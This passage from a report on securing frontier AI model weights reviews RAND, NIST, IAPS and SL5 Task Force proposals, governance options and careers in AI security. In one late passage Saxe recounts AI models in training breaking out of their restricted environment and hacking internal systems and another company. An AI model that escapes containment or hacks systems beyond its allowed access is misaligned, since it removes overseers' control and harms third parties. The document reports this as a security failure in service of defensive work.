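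RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) avoids the training problem by protecting only models that are already trained. The proposed facility would be divided into strictly separate parts linked by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified. RAND argues that such a facility could be built to SL5 today with proven technology. Two years earlier, it judged that nobody could yet reach that level, and much of the difference is that this facility would do far less. Its connections would be limited, its software fixed, and few people could enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

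Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached similar choices by starting from the losses they wanted to prevent and removing every feature they could do without. Their proposed data center has no networking, and they accept delays and interruptions. They saw limited promise in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose system. Their stripped-down design may be right for a military user who can wait for an answer, but it would not suit a company with millions of customers. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence rests on the components rather than on a working facility. The weights would also need protection wherever the developer trained them, before they reached such a data center.

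NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, is the least demanding of the three. It compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and identifies the differences. It recommends logging users' requests, checking every user and device continuously, using confidential computing, and requiring human approval for critical actions. Some high-security sites could also limit data rates in both directions. The draft is voluntary for private companies and covers only the computing environment, leaving buildings, staff and supply chains to other work.

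Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that detailed monitoring is hard to combine with the speed AI work requires, in data centers where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. They also list training across several sites as a threat because it exposes internal connections to interception, but they offer no specific remedy. NIST took comments on the document until September 25, 2026, and intends it as groundwork for later guidelines. Work on the standard IAPS asked for has therefore begun, but the Task Force's draft has far more usable guidance for a developer that wants to stop a state.

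### Why companies spend too little

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that companies' security is weak because they compete with each other and because the harm from a breach falls on others. A developer that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not, and if a foreign state plants a backdoor in an AI system for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits do not suffer. Nevo does not expect the market to correct either problem.

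These problems call for different remedies. Public money can pay for security against harms that a company has no reason to count. It helps less with the race between developers, who worry that security work will slow them down, because a grant cannot make up for lost time. A rule that applies to every US developer removes the disadvantage against domestic rivals, but not against foreign ones.

Nevo proposed a national sprint of two to three years, coordinated by the White House. Federal agencies would fund safer software and chips, help companies screen their staff, and study whether an SL5 data center is feasible. The next step would be small pilot sites for inference, which RAND's later design suits well. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's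 national laboratories. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into strategically important AI systems every quarter.

The purpose is to have SL5 available before anyone needs it. Nevo stresses that developing the tools does not itself slow down AI, since companies need not use them immediately. The Task Force also wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Preparing early is sensible because buildings and chips take a long time, but someone has to pay for shielding that may never be needed. Even once SL5 is available, the first company to switch would lose time to its competitors. Nevo leaves open whether adoption would be required, rewarded or voluntary, and that decision may matter as much as the engineering.

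IAPS's later proposals are more modest. Rosen and Covino wrote *After Mythos* in response to Anthropic's decision that its Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking for public release. According to PYMNTS's *IAPS Recommends Federal Action to Secure Frontier AI Models From Theft*, the memo recommends that agencies speed up standards for high-security data centers, test advanced defenses with industry, and offer voluntary threat detection wherever companies keep frontier weights. War on the Rocks reports that the memo also calls for one federal body to bring together information about AI risks. The government could start on most of this quickly, but voluntary help does little about the race. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) goes further, proposing that AI data centers be designated critical infrastructure and subject to federal minimums for cyber and physical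 security.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven US systems for enforcing security rules, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They derived four options for AI and rated each by judgment:

| Approach | Developers covered | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
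| Government-enforced standards | All with high-risk models | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Those that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Those that choose to take part | Low | Low | Light |

Only the first option is designed to defend against states. It would need an act of Congress, and it would let the regulator inspect sites, run its own break-in tests and suspend a company's operations. Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one option over the others. They think strict rules may be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the risk is smaller.

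### The case against

The cost of construction is the weakest objection. Tens of billions of dollars is a lot of public money, but IAPS reports that US data center operators plan to invest hundreds of billions every year.

Slower research is a more serious drawback. Under the SL5 draft, staff who need the weights would wait for their code to pass testing and would work under close monitoring, and the most trusted would accept restrictions on where they could work after leaving. Some would probably go to a competitor instead. Safety work would suffer too, since interpretability researchers are among those who most need access to the weights. Mitch and colleagues add that overly strict rules could keep small firms out and harm US competitiveness. These drawbacks are a good reason for reserving SL5 for the few models that warrant it, but not for leaving the management network unguarded.

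Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that tighter control of frontier models could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money away from repairing the vulnerable systems that AI-enabled hackers attack. Nevo's government-owned data centers would concentrate power especially heavily, because the state would physically hold the most capable models. His essay does not discuss what would restrain the state. Government ownership also would not guarantee security, since IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

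Some government involvement is still hard to avoid at SL5, because companies lack the state's powers to vet staff and its intelligence about attackers. In a reasonable division, developers would keep their weights and pay to protect them, under minimum standards that apply to all of them. The government would pay for the research, vetting and test attacks that no single company has reason to fund. This arrangement would address both of Nevo's market failures without moving the models into government buildings, although the agencies that test a company's defenses would also learn how to get past them.

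## Working in AI security

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that there was "an enormous need" for more people who understand cyber and physical security. He especially wanted people who would prepare for future models, since many specialists already handle routine security. He disclosed that he was recruiting for RAND at the time, so he had a stake in the claim. Later evidence supports him on experienced staff, but beginners face a much harder job market.

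### Who is in short supply

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social benefit, publishes a review of this path, once titled "Information security in high-impact areas". The 2026 version, *AI security*, argues that besides protecting model weights from theft, security staff can stop an AI system from getting around its controls and build the checks that would let rival countries verify an agreement to limit AI.

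80,000 Hours recommends the career mainly to people who already have security experience. It argues that they can teach themselves the AI they need, while learning to think like an attacker takes time and practice. It considers the shortage of workers worst in infrastructure security, hardware and verification, and for people who combine long security experience with a real understanding of machine learning.

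Surveys of the wider security industry show a similar pattern. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports on 947 respondents. When asked to choose, 60 percent of organizations said that lacking the right skills was a bigger problem than lacking staff. Posts requiring 15 or more years of experience were the hardest to fill for 27 percent, compared with 4 percent for entry-level posts. ISC2 (2025), an association that certifies security professionals, found that 59 percent of its respondents had critical or significant skill needs. It also stopped estimating how many workers the industry lacks because, according to *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*, respondents now care more about skills than headcount. Both organizations sell training or certificates, so they benefit from this conclusion. Neither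 survey is specifically about AI companies.

AI companies also favor experienced applicants. Anthropic offers $405,000 to $485,000 a year for a *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026), whose job includes protecting model weights, and asks for at least eight years in software engineering. It posted the job in February and was still listing it in late August. OpenAI offers $266,000 to $385,000 plus equity for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* and asks for at least five years of experience. Pay is lower outside engineering, with OpenAI offering $126,000 to $175,000 plus equity for a *Personnel Security Specialist*. The high salaries and the six-month listing are consistent with a shortage of candidates, although a company may also keep a listing open to hire several people.

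Joshua Saxe, Meta's former technical lead for AI security, described a similar problem outside the companies. He told the podcast ChinaTalk in 2026 that donors would gladly fund a new organization to track how attackers and defenders use AI, but that "we are bottlenecked by talent". He wanted it run by someone who knows AI, cybersecurity and statistical forecasting and can also explain the results to policymakers, a combination few people have.

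### Technical work

Nevo divides the field into technical and policy work. Technical staff build and test secure systems. At Anthropic, they design authentication for people and machines inside the training infrastructure and guard against tampered software from suppliers. OpenAI's insider threat engineers write rules that flag suspicious access, help the legal and personnel departments investigate, and weigh each control against the inconvenience it causes. Cloud providers and chipmakers need people for tasks an AI developer can't do alone, such as guarding rented buildings and designing confidential computing into a chip. Governments also hire for bodies such as Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

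People can also enter the field through the SL5 Task Force. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists hardware engineers and technical program managers among its participants, alongside security researchers. The task force's leader, Lisa Thiergart, has since founded a laboratory called Security Level 5, which is prototyping a data center with frontier developers. She and two colleagues also mentor fellows at MATS, a research training program. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes possible projects, including physically testing data center components and measuring how an isolated network affects researchers' productivity. Applicants need at least three years of security or infrastructure engineering and some experience leading a project, and the mentors discourage applications from anyone who needs "heavily structured guidance".

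Red-teaming, in which a company hires people to attack its own defenses, is a good illustration of how demanding this work is. Nevo pointed out that nobody can prove from first principles that a system is secure, because one badly written line of code can undermine it. He therefore favored having a very talented team try to steal the weights. But a weak exercise only creates false confidence, so he set conditions:

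- The team has the skills of the attacker that the company fears, including physical entry and the manipulation of people as well as hacking.
- It has enough time, money and tools. Where no company could match a state's resources, the team gets a head start, such as working credentials, a description of the defenses, or a few "cards" that each count as a zero-day.
- It may try a wide range of attacks, including break-ins and approaches to employees, within ethical limits.
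- The company's defenders receive no reports of what the team is doing.
- The team's pay depends partly on whether it succeeds, and success includes staying undetected.
- If the government or the public will rely on the result, the team comes from outside the company.

The head starts stand in for things a capable attacker could obtain, so a company can't dismiss a successful attack because the testers had them. Nevo had also heard organizations say that their testers always get in but the defenders always notice. That is weak evidence of good detection if nobody rewarded the testers for staying hidden. Under his conditions, an outside team knows the defenses in detail and could leak them, so the company has to vet its testers as carefully as its staff. An applicant can learn a lot about an employer by asking how it ran its last exercise and what it changed afterwards.

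### Policy work

Nevo called a lack of technically informed policy people "a really key bottleneck" for governments, think tanks and AI companies. Someone in this role might draft a standard, write the security terms on which a government department will buy a model, or tell a legislator which requirements an inspector could check. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist* describes how a policy organization such as RAND chooses a goal and proposes a strategy, which a technical organization then turns into something usable. Companies adopt the result because someone sells it to them, an industry standard includes it, or a law requires it.

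RAND, IAPS, NIST and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all do this kind of work. The Forum's *AI Security Manager* describes a job developing best practices and building agreement about threats.

Many of these policy posts require a technical background. RAND's *Associate AI Security Resident* is a three-year appointment that combines technical research with policy analysis, and candidates need engineering experience, programming skills and a record of managing technical projects. RAND's *Mid/Senior AI and Information Security Analyst* requires a master's degree in computing or a related field with five years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree with ten. Some openings are for people with other backgrounds, such as an AI security residency in legal research listed in ClearanceJobs' *RAND Corporation Jobs in D.C*.

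Security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, is a further barrier. RAND's analyst post may require one for some projects, and only US citizens can get it. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that a government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each applicant, usually after making a conditional job offer. Newcomers therefore can't get cleared before looking for work. The applicant completes a detailed questionnaire, an investigator checks it, and an official decides. Applicants who are refused can lose the job. People who can't be cleared in the United States can still look for work at AI companies. Anthropic sponsors visas, though not for every role or candidate, and 80,000 Hours considers Britain the second most important place for this work.

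### Two people deciding

An engineer who has spent five years managing access rights and encryption keys for a bank's cloud systems would not exactly fit Anthropic's senior post, which asks for eight years' experience, or OpenAI's, which asks for five in detection or insider risk. But Anthropic also has a cloud security team whose job includes controls for model weights, which is close to what she already does, and the MATS fellowship would suit her if she has led a project. Her first step is to apply, since 80,000 Hours advises experienced people to do so at once without retraining, and a few applications would take her only some evenings.

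Someone considering AI security can test their fit with the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a 45-page document that divides its controls into ten families. They could choose one family, spend two weekends designing how a cloud system they know would meet it, and ask a colleague to find a way around the design. Enjoying the argument and producing a better second version is a good sign. Someone who mainly wants a checklist to know when they have finished will probably dislike the field, because it has so few settled answers.

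A year into the job, a security engineer should ask whether anything she has built makes the weights harder to steal. She may have chosen the wrong employer if her managers keep rejecting her designs, and probably the wrong field if she is still waiting for others to set her tasks. Either mistake is fairly easy to recover from, because banks will still want her skills.

An analyst who has written telecommunications policy for a legislature for four years and has never programmed is taking a bigger risk. His first step is to find a security engineer willing to criticize his work, and his second is to choose a narrow question where law matters more than code. A good one would be how far a private company may go in vetting its staff, since the SL5 draft leaves part of that question open.

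For his test, he could spend a month on a four-page memo that recommends one rule, explains which kind of attack it would stop, and describes how an inspector would check compliance. He can easily correct mistakes of vocabulary. But if the engineer shows him that the rule would not stop the attack, and his second draft has the same flaw, he needs technical training before he applies for anything.

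If after a year in the work he still can't judge which of two proposals gives more protection without asking someone, that would be a sign that he chose wrongly. He would then do better in a part of AI policy that depends less on engineering. If he can, he will also bring knowledge of how laws and government contracts work, which most security engineers lack.

### Reasons to hesitate

A company that pays security staff more than $400,000 should be able to hire them without appealing to their conscience. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser reported in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* that they had struggled to hire security professionals who were not motivated by reducing global catastrophic risks. But they were hiring for themselves and for organizations they funded, and a rich AI company is in a very different position.

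Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, argued in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5, which he guessed would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. High pay attracts people to build the protection that companies want to buy, and someone who cares about the protection they won't buy can look for jobs that provide it. But someone who takes a well-paid job at a leading company mostly displaces the next-best candidate, and adds only the difference between the two. That difference is probably larger at a small research group or a government office with few qualified applicants.

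Security work may also help a company develop AI faster. An older *80,000 Hours career review* considered security safer than other technology jobs in this respect, because the harm from a hack often falls on outsiders who trusted the company, and this is even more true of stolen weights. But security engineers also make their colleagues more productive. OpenAI's security team lists "enabling researchers" among its principles, and good protection may allow a company to train or release a model it would otherwise hold back under its own policy. Someone who believes speed is the main danger has good reason to prefer working in government or at a think tank.

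A third worry is that one employee can achieve little when managers won't accept the drawbacks of security measures, and Saxe's account supports it. He described how models OpenAI was training broke out of their restricted environment, hacked the company's internal systems and then hacked another company, Hugging Face. In his view, known measures such as tighter restrictions and human monitoring would have prevented this, but pressure to release models quickly had led to poor security across the industry. He added that safety staff can struggle to get their measures adopted.

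In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Karnofsky answers that if many excellent security people all said a system was unsafe, their clear warning would replace today's confusion. Security teams can also grow quickly. Ladish recalled that Anthropic's went from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. But Karnofsky's argument is about many employees, and a single one can still lose every dispute. Before accepting a job, a candidate should ask who can overrule the security team and when the team last delayed something. The objection also strengthens the case for policy work, since a binding rule changes which trade-offs managers have to accept.

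AI is taking over some security work. When Firefox's developers began using Anthropic's Mythos model, they fixed more security bugs in a month than in the whole previous year, according to 80,000 Hours. The SANS Institute found that 32 percent of organizations whose security roles were changing had reduced the number of analysts who monitor for attacks, traditionally an entry-level job. Yet only 16 percent reported a smaller headcount because of AI, and 34 percent of organizations adding roles had hired specialists in AI security. People still have to inspect buildings and hardware, investigate colleagues, persuade managers and decide which systems to trust.

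This reply depends on the March 2026 survey, and test results that AISI published in December indicate that AI models have become much better at hacking since the survey came out. 80,000 Hours itself warns that work in this field may not stay useful for long. That is a serious risk for a student who needs several years of training first, but a much smaller one for an engineer who could start next month.
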